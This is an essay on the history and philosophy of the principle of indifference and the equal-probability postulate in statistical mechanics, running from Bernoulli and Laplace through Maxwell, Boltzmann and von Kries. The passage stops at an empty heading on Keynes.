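# Equal probabilities for hidden states: the principle of indifference in statistical mechanics and in general reasoning

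## The assumption and its origin in games of chance (1713–1866)

Statistical mechanics explains the bulk properties of matter, such as pressure and temperature, through the behaviour of its particles. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody can find out where each one is or how fast it is moving. Physicists therefore make an assumption about any isolated system in equilibrium, meaning one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings and whose measurable properties have stopped changing. They assume that every detailed arrangement of its particles that fits the measurements is equally probable. Predictions from this equal-probability postulate agree very well with experiment.

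The postulate closely resembles an older rule about belief, the principle of indifference, under which possibilities deserve equal degrees of belief when the evidence favors none of them over the others. Someone who knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors follows this rule by giving each door a degree of belief of 1/3. Physicists and philosophers disagree about how the postulate and the principle are related. On one view, the postulate is the principle of indifference applied to molecules. On another, it is a claim about how matter behaves that happens to use the same arithmetic, and whether it is true does not depend on what anyone knows.

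### A gas of one hundred molecules

In a small example, a box holds 100 numbered molecules, and an imaginary line divides it into equal left and right halves. A microstate is a complete description of the hidden configuration. For a real gas it would give the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule and 600 for the whole box. Phase space is the space of all such microstates, so for this gas it has 600 dimensions. The size of a region in phase space is its phase volume, which physicists find by multiplying ranges of positions and momenta.

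The toy version records only which half each molecule is in. A list of 100 entries, such as "left, right, right, left…", then serves as the microstate. This simplification does little harm here because the two halves are the same size, so each list corresponds to the same phase volume if the molecules hardly affect one another.

Now suppose the only available instrument counts the molecules on the left. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share the same measured quantities, so there are 101 macrostates here, one for each count from 0 to 100. The lists and the counts are different partitions of the same possibilities, meaning two ways to divide them into cases of which exactly one is true. A person who is unsure which case is true can assign each case a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences across a partition should add up to 1.

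Each molecule can be on the left or the right, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If all of them are equally probable, the probability of any count is the number of lists that produce it divided by 2¹⁰⁰. About 1.01 × 10²⁹ lists put exactly 50 molecules on the left, so the probability of an even split is 0.080. The probability of a count from 40 to 60 is 0.965. Only one list puts every molecule on the left, and its probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

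As the number of molecules grows, the probability concentrates more sharply around an even split. The typical departure from an even split is half the square root of the number of molecules. That is 5 molecules out of 100, but about 5 × 10¹¹ out of 10²⁴, or half a trillionth of the total, which no ordinary instrument could detect. The assumption about hidden arrangements therefore leads to a confident prediction that the air in a room will stay evenly spread, even though each arrangement is individually unpredictable.

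### Four meanings of "equally probable"

The statement that all 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements are equally probable can mean at least four things, and people arguing about the postulate often switch from one meaning to another.

The assumption of equal probabilities can describe a state of mind. Someone who knows only that the box holds 100 molecules has no reason to favour any arrangement, and so gives each a credence of 1/2¹⁰⁰. This would remain reasonable even if, unknown to them, the molecules were frozen in place.

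It can instead be a claim about motion: over a long enough period, the gas spends an equal share of its time in every arrangement. This claim would be false if the molecules were frozen in place or if a thin wall divided the box down the middle. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann later based arguments on the share of time a gas spends in its arrangements. Even if the toy gas changed its arrangement a trillion times a second, it would need at least 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe, to pass through all of them once.

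Equal frequency over repeated preparations is a separate claim. It means that if an experimenter fills many boxes by the same procedure and looks at each after the same delay, every arrangement turns up equally often. Whether this is true depends on the procedure. If the gas enters through a valve on the left and the experimenter looks immediately, arrangements crowded to the left will be far more common than others.

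Finally, a physicist may use the equal weights only for counting, and need not believe that 1/2¹⁰⁰ is the exact probability of anything. On this reading, the physicist claims that the overwhelming majority of arrangements are close to evenly spread, and that a gas can be expected to behave as most of its arrangements do, which later writers call typicality. This reading tolerates large errors in the weights. Even if the all-left arrangement were a billion times more probable than the equal weights imply, its probability would still be below 10⁻²¹.

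Textbooks tend to mix these together. Fitzpatrick (2016), in *Principle of Equal A Priori Probabilities*, a set of university lecture notes, first defines the probability of a property as a frequency, the share of an imagined collection of identical systems that have it. The notes then bring in time, since calculating the probabilities would mean following all these systems to see how long they spend in each state. Nobody can do that, so Fitzpatrick proposes to guess. His reason is that nothing in the laws of mechanics suggests that the system will be in one accessible state more often than in another. This step looks much more like the principle of indifference than like mechanics.

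Fitzpatrick compares the gas to a pack of cards that molecular collisions keep shuffling. The comparison is fair, partly because it shows how much the postulate takes for granted. Proving that the ace of spades has a chance of 1/52 would require studying how people shuffle, which Fitzpatrick expects to be part mathematics and part psychology. According to Fitzpatrick's notes, all attempts to prove the postulate rigorously have failed, and physicists accept it "quite simply because it works".

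### Equally possible cases

The arithmetic of equal cases comes from gambling. The Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli left a treatise on probability, the *Ars Conjectandi*, unfinished when he died in 1705. It was published in 1713, and its fourth part is available in English as Bernoulli, *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005). In it, Bernoulli defines probability as a degree of certainty, which is related to full certainty as a part is to a whole. He thought that a die's position, velocity and distance from the board when it leaves the hand determine how it falls. In his view, people regard the throw as a matter of chance because they know too little to calculate the result, just as they once regarded eclipses.

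Bernoulli argued that the six faces of a die have equal probabilities because the faces are alike and the weight is uniform, so there is no reason for one to turn up more easily than another. His argument combines two separate grounds, a physical fact about the die, which anybody can test with a balance, and the lack of a reason to expect one face in particular. The two nearly always go together in games of chance because, as Bernoulli pointed out, the inventors of the games took pains to make them fair.

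Outside games of chance, the possible cases may not be equally likely. Bernoulli imagined three ships that leave harbour, followed by a report that one of them has sunk. Going by the number of ships alone, each is equally likely to be the lost one. But anyone who remembers that one ship was old, badly rigged and in the hands of an inexperienced helmsman will suspect that ship. With diseases or the weather, we cannot even list the cases, let alone judge whether they are equally likely. Bernoulli advised estimating probabilities from observation instead. If 200 out of 300 men of the same age and constitution as a man called Titius died within ten years, then Titius is twice as likely to die in that time as to survive it.

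Bernoulli backed this advice with a theorem, now known as the law of large numbers. Suppose an urn contains 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones, and someone repeatedly draws a pebble, notes its colour and puts it back. With enough draws, the probability that the observed ratio of white to black falls within any chosen margin of 3 to 2 comes as close to certainty as one likes. He therefore held that one should start from equal cases where symmetry justifies them and learn frequencies from experience elsewhere.

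The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the lack of a reason a much larger role. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English version of an essay that grew out of a lecture of 1795, reduces the theory of chance to counting equally possible cases, meaning cases "such as we may be equally undecided about". The probability of an event is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases. Like Bernoulli, Laplace was a determinist. He wrote that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them lies in our ignorance.

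But Laplace also wrote that probability is relative partly to this ignorance and partly to our knowledge. He illustrated the point with three urns, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. For a person who does not know which urn holds the black balls, the probability of drawing black from urn C is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 when that person learns that urn A holds white balls, and to 1 when they learn that B does too, although the contents of C have not changed.

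He also explained why a hundred heads in a row astonish us. That sequence is as probable as any other single sequence of a hundred throws, but we sort sequences into regular and irregular ones, and the regular class is tiny. By the same reasoning, drawing the number 475813 from an urn of a million numbers surprises nobody, although it had only one chance in a million. The all-left gas is an exact parallel, because its single arrangement is as probable as any other but is the only one in its macrostate.

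Laplace knew that sequences of throws need not be equally probable even when heads and tails are equally probable on every single throw. In a later chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he considers a coin that favours one side by 1/20, when nobody knows which side. The chance of heads is then either 11/20 or 9/20. If these two values are treated as equally likely, the probability of heads on a single throw is exactly 1/2. But the probability of two heads in a row is the average of (11/20)² and (9/20)², which is 101/400 rather than 1/4, and the probability of heads followed by tails is only 99/400. Likewise, a credence of 1/2 that each molecule is on the left does not by itself make the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements equally probable. That also requires assuming that the position of one molecule provides no information about the others.

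### D'Alembert's three cases

Dividing belief equally requires deciding which cases to divide it among. This question came up in 1754 over a bet that a coin will show heads at least once in two throws. The usual calculation lists four combinations (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), three of which win, so the probability is 3/4. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, the mathematician who co-edited the French *Encyclopédie* with Denis Diderot, disagreed. He argued in *Croix ou Pile* that the game ends as soon as heads appears, so a first throw of heads is a single case. That leaves three cases (heads, tails-heads, tails-tails), two of which win, so he put the probability at 2/3.

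Exactly one of d'Alembert's three cases must occur, and the same is true of the usual four, so both lists are valid partitions. Louis Necker, a professor of mathematics in Geneva, identified the error in a letter that d'Alembert printed in *Gageure*, a later *Encyclopédie* article (1757). Necker accepted that the list of three was complete but denied that its cases were equally possible. Tails on the first throw is as easy to produce as heads. Tails followed by heads requires a second event that is just as difficult, so it must be less probable than heads on the first throw.

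Necker added an example with a die that has three faces, A, B and C. Suppose someone bets on throwing an A within four throws. Counting as d'Alembert did, stopping at the first A, gives 15 winning cases and 16 losing ones. For n throws the count is 2ⁿ − 1 against 2ⁿ, so by this method the bet never becomes even. The actual chance of at least one A in four throws is 65/81, or about 0.80. D'Alembert conceded that the objections, and this one above all, deserved attention. He still found it hard to see how the odds could be three to one when only two of the cases were favourable.

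Laplace settled the matter by giving d'Alembert's cases their proper weights. Heads on the first throw has probability 1/2 and tails then heads has probability 1/4, for a total of 3/4. Stopping the game early makes no difference to the coin. In 1,000 games, a probability of 3/4 implies about 750 wins, give or take about 14, while d'Alembert's figure implies 667. Experiments with real coins give close to 750.

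D'Alembert's answer would be understandable from someone who knew only that one of three things would happen. To find the correct weights, one has to know that the coin is symmetrical and that the first throw does not influence the second. Laplace himself called the exact assessment of the respective possibilities one of the most delicate points in the theory. Joseph Bertrand later showed, using chords drawn at random in a circle, that this assessment is even more delicate for quantities that vary continuously.

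### The rule of succession

Laplace's most ambitious use of equal weights concerned events whose probability is unknown. In one example, an urn holds two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. Either one ball is white or both are, and the chance of this result was 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Laplace gave the two hypotheses equal weights before the draws, so their probabilities afterwards are 1/5 and 4/5. The chance that the next draw is white is therefore 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

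The general rule replaces the two hypotheses with a continuous range. Let p be the unknown chance of success on each trial, let the trials be independent for any given value of p, and treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Suppose that n trials then produce s successes. Each value of p is now weighted by how well it predicted the result, that is, in proportion to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the probability of success on the next trial is the average of p under these new weights:

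∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the rule of succession. Before any trials it gives 1/2. After three successes in three trials it gives 4/5, and after 700 in 1,000 it gives 0.6996, hardly different from the observed frequency.

Before Laplace, the English minister Thomas Bayes had worked out how to reason backwards from results to causes, in a paper that his friend Richard Price published in 1764. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, nevertheless describes Laplace's memoir as the first widely read presentation of the method. The rule became notorious through one application. Laplace put the beginning of history 5,000 years back, at 1,826,213 days, and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Critics who ridicule the figure seldom quote his next sentence,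 where he added that the odds are incomparably greater for a person who understands what governs the days and seasons.

The rule also has a finite version, which connects it to the gas. Zabell (1989), in his history *The Rule of Succession*, traces this version to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799. They considered an urn with a fixed number of balls, treated every possible number of white balls as equally probable, and drew without replacement. The probability that the next ball is white is again (s + 1)/(n + 2), however many balls the urn holds. Zabell shows why the two results agree. If a uniformly chosen p generates a series of trials, every total number of successes is equally probable, so the two set-ups assign the same probability to every sequence of results.

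If molecules on the left of a box of 100 take the place of white balls, Laplace's assumption amounts to giving each of the 101 possible counts a probability of 1/101. The equal-probability postulate instead gives equal weight to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements. Both are ways of spreading belief equally over what one does not know about the same box.

| Event in the toy gas | Equal weight on each arrangement | Equal weight on each count |
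|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 molecules on the left | 0.080 | 0.0099 |
| Between 40 and 60 on the left | 0.965 | 0.208 |
| All 100 on the left | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0099 |
| The last molecule is on the left, given that the other 99 are | 0.5 | 0.990 |

A physicist who followed Laplace's rule here would expect one box in 101 to have an empty right half, which is not how real gases behave. Giving equal weight to each arrangement instead makes it impossible to learn about one molecule from the others. Even after 99 molecules have all been found on the left, the hundredth is equally likely to be on either side. That is sensible for molecules that move independently, but it would be foolish to reason this way about an urn whose contents someone else had chosen.

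### Can ignorance yield frequencies?

The English mathematician George Boole made much the same comparison in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). He considered an urn with a very large number of balls and gave equal weight to every way of colouring them. The probability that the next ball would be white then stayed at 1/2, however many white balls had been drawn in a row. Laplace's followers had started from an equal distribution of the same ignorance but derived a contradictory answer, (s + 1)/(n + 2). Boole concluded that the choice of hypothesis was arbitrary and that probability theory offered no basis for making it.

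Boole accepted that probability depends on what a person knows, and defined it as "expectation founded upon partial knowledge" (quoted on the website Today in Science History). He objected to filling a gap in that knowledge with an assumption and then presenting the result as if it followed from the data. His weighting of the urn also shows that equal weights can be far from neutral, because someone who gives every colouring of a large urn the same probability is almost certain, before drawing a single ball, that about half of the balls are white.

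John Venn, a Cambridge logician, objected to the rule on empirical grounds. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), he treated probabilities as proportions in long series of events, such as the share of heads in many coin tosses or the share of men who die at a given age. Someone who has never observed a series has no information about its proportions, and being equally undecided between two outcomes does not show that they occur equally often. Zabell credits the same thought, expressed as *ex nihilo nihil* ("nothing comes from nothing"), to another English critic, Robert Leslie Ellis.

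Venn's main target was Augustus De Morgan, the mathematician who had done most to spread Laplace's ideas in England, and De Morgan had already indicated how a defender might reply. He held that the rule applies to what he called a pure induction, where a person knows only the record of successes and failures. The resulting probabilities are "merely minima", as Zabell quotes him, and other knowledge may raise them. Price had made a similar reservation about the sunrise. He imagined a person newly brought into the world who watches the sun return each day, and he warned that such calculations assume total prior ignorance of nature. On this reading, the rule describes how far it is reasonable to expect something on very little evidence, not how often it happens, so a low frequency would not refute the rule.

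This is a good answer to Venn. A bookmaker forced to quote odds on an unfamiliar event has to choose some initial odds, and that choice usually matters less as results come in. It is a weaker answer to Boole, because it does not explain why reasonable people should spread belief evenly over the possible values of p, or over the counts, when they could just as well spread it over the colourings. Zabell points out that the assumption that events in nature resemble draws from an urn also needs defending. Boole had noticed this assumption too.

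The reply raises a further problem when applied to a gas. A pressure gauge on the wall of the box gives the same reading whatever anyone believes about the molecules. If the equal weights describe only reasonable belief, something else has to explain why the readings match the predictions made from those weights.

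## Maxwell and Boltzmann: from time spent to arrangements counted (1860–1884)

The physicists who brought probability into the theory of gases in the 1860s needed results that would agree with measured pressures. James Clerk Maxwell, a Scottish physicist, began with an argument close to Laplace's. Seven years later he replaced it with an argument about collisions, and Ludwig Boltzmann then tried to derive the probabilities from motion alone.

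### Maxwell's two derivations

In 1860 Maxwell asked how many molecules of a gas have velocities within given limits after a great many collisions. Uffink (2006), in *Compendium of the foundations of classical statistical physics*, reconstructs his answer. Maxwell assumed that a velocity's components u, v and w along three perpendicular directions are independent, so that the share of molecules with a given velocity is a product, g(u)g(v)g(w). He also assumed that no direction is special, so that this share depends only on u² + v² + w². Only an exponential function is smooth and satisfies both conditions, so the share must be proportional to e^(−(u² + v² + w²)/B), where B rises in proportion to the temperature. This is Maxwell's law, which led to the surprising prediction, later confirmed by experiments, that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its density.

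Neither assumption involves collisions, and the derivation would also work for molecules that passed through one another. Maxwell seems to have relied on symmetry and ignorance. In 1867 he restated the independence assumption in terms of whether *knowledge* of one component affects the probability of another. Uffink thinks Maxwell borrowed the argument from an 1850 essay by the astronomer John Herschel about a marksman's shots at a target. Herschel justified the symmetry of the shots by "our state of complete ignorance" of what causes the errors. Ellis was criticizing this same essay when he wrote *ex nihilo nihil*.

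By 1867 Maxwell considered his first derivation "precarious". In his new derivation, two molecules enter a collision with velocities v₁ and v₂ and leave it with velocities v₁′ and v₂′. He assumed that the number of such collisions is proportional to f(v₁)f(v₂), where f is the share of molecules with a given velocity. This treats the velocities of molecules that are about to collide as independent. The distribution of velocities stays the same if each kind of collision happens as often as its reverse, which requires f(v₁)f(v₂) = f(v₁′)f(v₂′). Maxwell's law meets this condition because a collision does not change the total energy of the pair.

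Maxwell also wanted to show that his law was the only possible one. To do so, he had to rule out that molecules go through some cycle of velocities more often in one order than in the reverse. He argued that nobody could give a reason why one order should be more common. Boltzmann replied in 1872 that this assumed what Maxwell had set out to prove, because if molecules did change their velocities more often in one direction, that fact would itself be the reason. So even the argument from collisions relied on the lack of a reason at its weakest step.

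### Probability as time spent

Boltzmann gave probability a mechanical meaning in an 1868 paper. He defined the probability that a molecule's speed lies in a certain range as the fraction of a very long time that the molecule spends in that range. In the same sentence, he equated this with the fraction of molecules whose speeds are in that range at one moment. The two fractions can differ. If half the molecules of a gas were always fast and the other half always slow, half would be fast at any moment, but each molecule would be fast either all of the time or none of it.

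The last part of the paper moves from particular models of a gas to any isolated system of N particles, whatever the forces between them. As the particles move, the microstate traces a path through phase space. The energy stays constant, so the path stays on the energy surface, the set of microstates with that energy. (Allowing a tiny range of energies gives the surface a slight thickness, so that its regions have volumes.) Boltzmann took the probability of a region to be the fraction of a very long time that the path spends there.

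He then used the fact that motion preserves phase volume. If the microstates in a small region A move to a region A′ one second later, the two regions have the same volume. The system is in A′ exactly when it was in A one second earlier, so over a long time it spends equally long in each. The same holds for every later position of the region, so the time spent per unit of volume is the same all along the path.

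Boltzmann's remaining assumption was that this one path passes through every microstate on the energy surface. This is the original ergodic hypothesis, although neither he nor Maxwell used the name. If it is true, the system spends the same time per unit of phase volume everywhere on the surface, and the probability of any region is its share of the phase volume. This is the uniform, or microcanonical, distribution. Here the equal-probability postulate is a conclusion about the system's motion and does not depend on anyone's ignorance of its state.

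From this distribution Boltzmann recovered Maxwell's law without describing a single collision. Suppose the positions of the particles leave a total K for their kinetic energy, and each particle has mass m. The squares of the 3N components of momentum then add up to 2mK, so the possible momenta form a sphere in 3N dimensions. Spreading probability evenly over that sphere makes the probability of a value p for any one component proportional to

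(1 − p²/2mK)^((3N − 3)/2).

When N is very large and the average energy per component is κ = K/3N, this becomes e^(−p²/4mκ), which is Maxwell's law for one component. Equal weights for the states of the whole gas thus produce very unequal weights for the momentum of a single molecule. Maxwell's law also gives every molecule some chance of having more energy than the entire gas, which the formula for finite N rules out.

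### Why motion preserves phase volume

The second step relies on a theorem now named after the French mathematician Joseph Liouville, whose version dates from 1838. Boltzmann and Maxwell apparently did not know of his version. In *Ergodicity*, a study of the original papers, Gallavotti (2018) finds that they proved the theorem repeatedly without mentioning Liouville.

For one particle on a line, phase space is a plane with the position q and the momentum p as its axes. Let H(q, p) be the energy. The laws of mechanics in the form due to William Rowan Hamilton are

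dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

A small rectangle of microstates keeps the same area as it moves. Its left and right edges move at slightly different speeds, so its width grows at the relative rate ∂²H/∂q∂p. Its top and bottom edges also move at different speeds, so its height grows at the relative rate −∂²H/∂p∂q. These rates add up to zero, so any relative gain in width comes with an equal relative loss in height. The rectangle may also slant, but that does not affect its area. With more particles, the same cancellation happens for each position and its momentum.

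For example, suppose particles of mass 1 start with positions between 0 and 1 and momenta between 1 and 2, and no force acts on them. Their positions and momenta fill a square of area 1. Ten seconds later, the slowest particles are between 10 and 11 and the fastest between 20 and 21. The square has become a long slanting strip, but its area is still 1.

Liouville's theorem implies that the uniform distribution is stationary, meaning it does not change with time. Motion carries each region to another of equal volume, which already had the same probability, so the distribution stays uniform. Equilibrium requires a stationary distribution because the gas's measurable properties have stopped changing.

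Phase volume also stays the same when a physicist describes the particle by a different quantity, such as Q = q² instead of the position q. An even spread over q is not an even spread over Q, but momentum has to change along with position. Mechanics defines momentum as the rate at which kinetic energy rises with velocity. If Q = f(q), the velocity of Q is f′(q) times that of q, so the new momentum is P = p/f′(q). With Q = q² and q close to 3, a short range of positions becomes six times as long and a range of momenta shrinks to a sixth, so their product is unchanged.

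Coordinates such as Q and P, for which Hamilton's equations keep their form, are called canonical. Some canonical coordinates mix positions with momenta, so a more general argument is necessary. For a single pair, the new coordinates are canonical if

(∂Q/∂q)(∂P/∂p) − (∂Q/∂p)(∂P/∂q) = 1,

and the left-hand side is also the factor by which the change of coordinates multiplies small areas. Areas therefore stay the same, and a similar result holds for any number of particles. According to Gallavotti, this property would have saved Boltzmann several pages of algebra in 1868.

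The property determines which variables to spread probability over only if one has already decided to use canonical variables. Position and kinetic energy are not a canonical pair, and spreading probability evenly over them gives a different distribution from spreading it evenly over canonical variables. Boltzmann encountered this difference in 1877.

### Other distributions that last

The uniform distribution is not always the only stationary one. Suppose a thin wall divides the box of 100 molecules into left and right halves, so that the number of molecules on the left can never change. Any distribution that spreads probability evenly over the microstates with the same count will then stay constant over time, whatever weights it gives the 101 possible counts. This includes the distribution that follows from Laplace's rule, which gives each count a weight of 1/101.

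The same thing happens whenever some quantity besides energy stays constant. *The Foundational Role of Ergodic Theory* (Badino 2005) shows how a further constant cuts the energy surface into separate parts, so that a path starting in one part never reaches another. Liouville's theorem explains why probability should stay even within a part, but it doesn't determine how to divide probability between the parts.

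Boltzmann repeatedly mentioned a gas whose molecules all lie on one line between two parallel walls and collide only head-on. Half move one way and half the other, all at the same speed. This distribution of velocities is very different from Maxwell's, but it persists forever. The ergodic hypothesis excludes all such cases, because a path that visits every microstate leaves no separate set of microstates for a second stationary distribution to occupy. Liouville's theorem does not show that the stationary distribution is unique, so the derivation needs the ergodic hypothesis and is only as well supported as that hypothesis.

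### What Boltzmann and Maxwell doubted

Boltzmann knew those reasons were thin. On the last page of the 1868 paper he admitted that a system that keeps repeating a short cycle would be an exception, but he argued that the slightest outside disturbance, such as one passing atom, would destroy the cycle. He later wrote in the margin of his own copy that this was still dubious, and that nobody had proved a system would visit every state even with such an atom present. In a second paper of 1868 he tested the idea on a model simple enough to solve, and compared the moving microstate to a light moving so fast that the whole energy surface would seem evenly lit.

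In 1871 Boltzmann first called the assumption a hypothesis. He thought that "the great irregularity of the thermal motion" and the many forces acting on a body made it probable that its atoms pass through all positions and velocities compatible with their energy. At the end of the paper he conceded that there was no proof that warm bodies satisfy the hypothesis, or even that they could.

Just before stating it, he discussed a particle that springs pull back towards a centre, with different strengths in two perpendicular directions. Its potential energy is ax² + by². The particle repeats a closed curve if the square root of a/b is a fraction such as 4/7, but if the root is irrational, the path never closes. It then comes as close as one likes to every point of a rectangle, though it misses most of them. Boltzmann took this to mean that the particle visits every point. The Stanford Encyclopedia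 of Philosophy's *Boltzmann’s Work in Statistical Physics* (2004) uses the example to argue that when he wrote of visiting all states, he meant only coming arbitrarily close to them. Gallavotti disagrees, arguing that Boltzmann thought of phase space as a finite number of small cells, which the system passes through one after another before starting again.

The disagreement matters because mathematicians proved in 1913 that no path can pass through every point of the energy surface of a realistic gas. If Gallavotti's reading is right, that result does not refute Boltzmann. The springs are some evidence against this reading, since the distinction between rational and irrational numbers makes no sense for a finite set of cells. They also illustrate a deeper problem for either reading, because a path can be intricate and still not cover the energy surface. The energy in each of the two directions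 stays constant separately, so even the irrational curve stays in a small part of the surface.

Maxwell returned to the subject in 1879 and stated the assumption more plainly than Boltzmann had. The system must, "sooner or later", pass through every phase (his word for a microstate) that its energy allows. He then listed exceptions. A system free of outside forces has to satisfy six equations besides that of energy. If the forces between particles grow in proportion to their distance, the whole motion repeats. Maxwell hoped that the walls of the vessel would help, because each impact moves the system from one undisturbed path to another. He admitted that a satisfactory conclusion was hard to reach in so complex a case, but asserted "with considerable confidence" that, unless the walls had a special shape, the system would eventually visit every phase.

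Maxwell's paper also presented the probabilities as proportions in a large collection of similar systems that start in different states. Boltzmann had used such a collection himself in 1871, but in 1881 he credited Maxwell with the approach and contrasted it with his own, which follows one system through time. The two approaches correspond to two of the meanings of "equally probable" distinguished earlier, repeated preparation and time spent. Without the ergodic hypothesis, they can give different probabilities.

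### Seven molecules and seven units of energy

In 1872 Boltzmann claimed to have proved that collisions must drive any gas towards Maxwell's law. In 1876 his friend and former teacher Josef Loschmidt pointed out that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards. If one reversed every velocity in a gas that had just reached equilibrium, the gas would pass back through its earlier states and leave equilibrium. Boltzmann answered that such starting states exist but are extremely improbable. That answer required a probability for the state of the whole gas, and in 1877 he set out to calculate it by counting arrangements.

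He began with an example that he called unrealistic but easy to handle (English translation in Sharp and Matschinsky 2015, *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper*). Seven molecules share seven equal units of energy, and each holds a whole number of units. A microstate, which Boltzmann called a complexion, specifies how much energy each molecule has. A macrostate specifies only how many molecules have no energy, how many have one unit, and so on. There are 1,716 microstates but only 15 macrostates, some of which appear below.

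| Energies of the seven molecules, in any order | Microstates | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 420 | 24.5% |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 210 | 12.2% |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 42 | 2.4% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 7 | 7 | 0.4% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.06% |

The figure of 420 is the number of ways to assign the listed energies to seven numbered molecules. There are 7! = 5,040 orderings, but swapping the three zeros with each other, or the two ones, makes no difference, so we divide by 3! × 2! = 12. The probabilities follow from giving each of the 1,716 microstates the same weight. If each macrostate had the same weight instead, each of the five rows of the table would have a probability of 1/15.

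Boltzmann explained the equal weights with an urn containing equal quantities of slips numbered from 0 to 7. Someone draws seven slips, one for each molecule, returns them and repeats this many times, discarding every set that does not add up to 7. About one set in 1,222 is kept, and each microstate appears equally often among those kept. The urn illustrates the assumption but does not justify it, because nobody has shown that molecules get their energy in the way the slips are drawn.

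In the most probable macrostate, the energy is divided very unequally. A particular molecule has no energy in 792 of the 1,716 microstates, one unit in 462 and two units in 252. With a very large number of molecules and an average of one unit each, about half would have none, a quarter would have one unit, an eighth would have two, and so on. Boltzmann identified thermal equilibrium with the macrostate that contains the most microstates. Apart from constants, the logarithm of their number matched entropy, which by the second law of thermodynamics never decreases in an isolated system.

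### Which cells are equal?

Real molecules can have any amount of energy, so Boltzmann next divided the range of energies into tiny cells of equal width and put the same number of slips in the urn for each. The share of molecules with kinetic energy x is then proportional to e^(−hx), where h depends on the average energy. In terms of speed ω, this share is proportional to ω e^(−hmω²/2). This is the correct law for discs sliding on a plane, for which Boltzmann had already counted energies successfully in 1868. But it is wrong for molecules in three-dimensional space, where Maxwell's law has ω² instead of ω.

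The discrepancy arises because equal steps of energy do not cover equal volumes in the space of possible velocities. Each velocity is a point in a space whose axes are the three components, and all velocities of a given speed form a sphere. If the first step of energy covers a volume of 1, the second covers 1.83 and the third 2.37. Energy cells therefore give slow molecules too much weight. They would leave 9.5% of the molecules with less than a tenth of the average energy, while Maxwell's law gives 4.0%. In two dimensions the spheres become circles, and equal steps of energy cover equal areas.

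Boltzmann then refilled the urn with slips that each carried the three components of a velocity, with the same number of slips for every small box of equal volume in velocity space. Nothing else in the calculation changed, and it now produced Maxwell's law.

He gave two reasons for the switch. The first was that motion preserves volume measured in positions and velocities (for molecules of a given mass, velocity is proportional to momentum), but not volume measured in positions, energies and directions. Compared with an even spread over velocities, energy cells divide the weight of each microstate by the product of the molecules' speeds, and collisions change that product. For example, two molecules with speeds of 5 and 5 can leave a collision with speeds of 1 and 7. Energy is conserved, because 25 + 25 = 1 + 49, but the product of the speeds falls from 25 to 7. A distribution based on energy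 cells would therefore not last. The second reason was that velocity cells led to a law he had already derived in other ways.

Uffink thinks the choice of cells still needs a justification, since it appears to be right only in that it gives the desired answer. This is slightly unfair to Boltzmann, because the preservation of volume counts against energy cells whatever answer they give. But the preservation of volume shows only that an even spread over velocities is one distribution that stays the same over time. To show that it is the only one, Boltzmann would have needed something like the ergodic hypothesis, and he wrote in 1881 that he had deliberately avoided that question in 1877. An appeal to ignorance would not have justified the choice either, because someone who knew nothing about a molecule's motion would have no more reason to spread belief evenly over its velocity than over its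 energy.

The count has two other limits. It assumes that each molecule has its own energy regardless of the others, which is strictly true only if the molecules exert no forces on one another. The size of a macrostate also does not by itself make a gas move into it. If the seven molecules never interacted, a gas that began with one unit of energy in each would stay that way forever, although this is the least probable of the 15 macrostates. We need some fact about motion to explain why real gases move towards the larger macrostates, and a separate assumption, which later physicists traced back to the early universe, to explain why they start in small ones.

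In the 1880s Boltzmann returned to studying motion and collections of systems. In 1884 he gave the name *Ergode* to a collection spread uniformly over the states of one energy, and the ergodic hypothesis was later named after it. He showed that averages over such a collection obey the same relations between heat, temperature and entropy as real bodies do. The theory's success strongly supported the uniform distribution. To explain why a single gas in a laboratory should behave like the average of an imaginary collection, he still needed the ergodic hypothesis. He lost confidence in it after 1885 and left it out of his *Lectures on Gas Theory* (1896–1898).

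## The same ignorance described in two ways (1886–1973)

When Boltzmann had to choose between cells of energy and cells of velocity, he could check which uniform distribution would remain unchanged after collisions. Someone who applies the principle of indifference to an unknown quantity usually has no such test. The strongest objection to the principle is that equal weights under one description of the possibilities become unequal under another, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer either description.

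### Von Kries asks for an objective basis

The German physiologist Johannes von Kries made the objection in 1886, in a book on the principles of probability. In one of his examples, we know only that one gram of a substance takes up between 1 and 3 cubic centimetres. If all volumes in that range are equally probable, the chance that the gram takes up at most 2 cubic centimetres is 1/2. But density is mass divided by volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1 gram per cubic centimetre, and a volume of at most 2 means a density of at least 1/2. If all densities in that range are equally probable, the chance is 3/4.

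Von Kries concluded that equal probabilities need an objective basis, and that being undecided between cases is not enough. He called the range of circumstances that would bring about an outcome its *Spielraum*. Outcomes are equally probable only if their ranges are equal on some measure that is not arbitrary. The ranges also have to be original, meaning they do not result from earlier circumstances that could have favoured one of them. A fair die comes close to meeting these conditions, but the unknown density does not unless we learn how somebody picked the substance.

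### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

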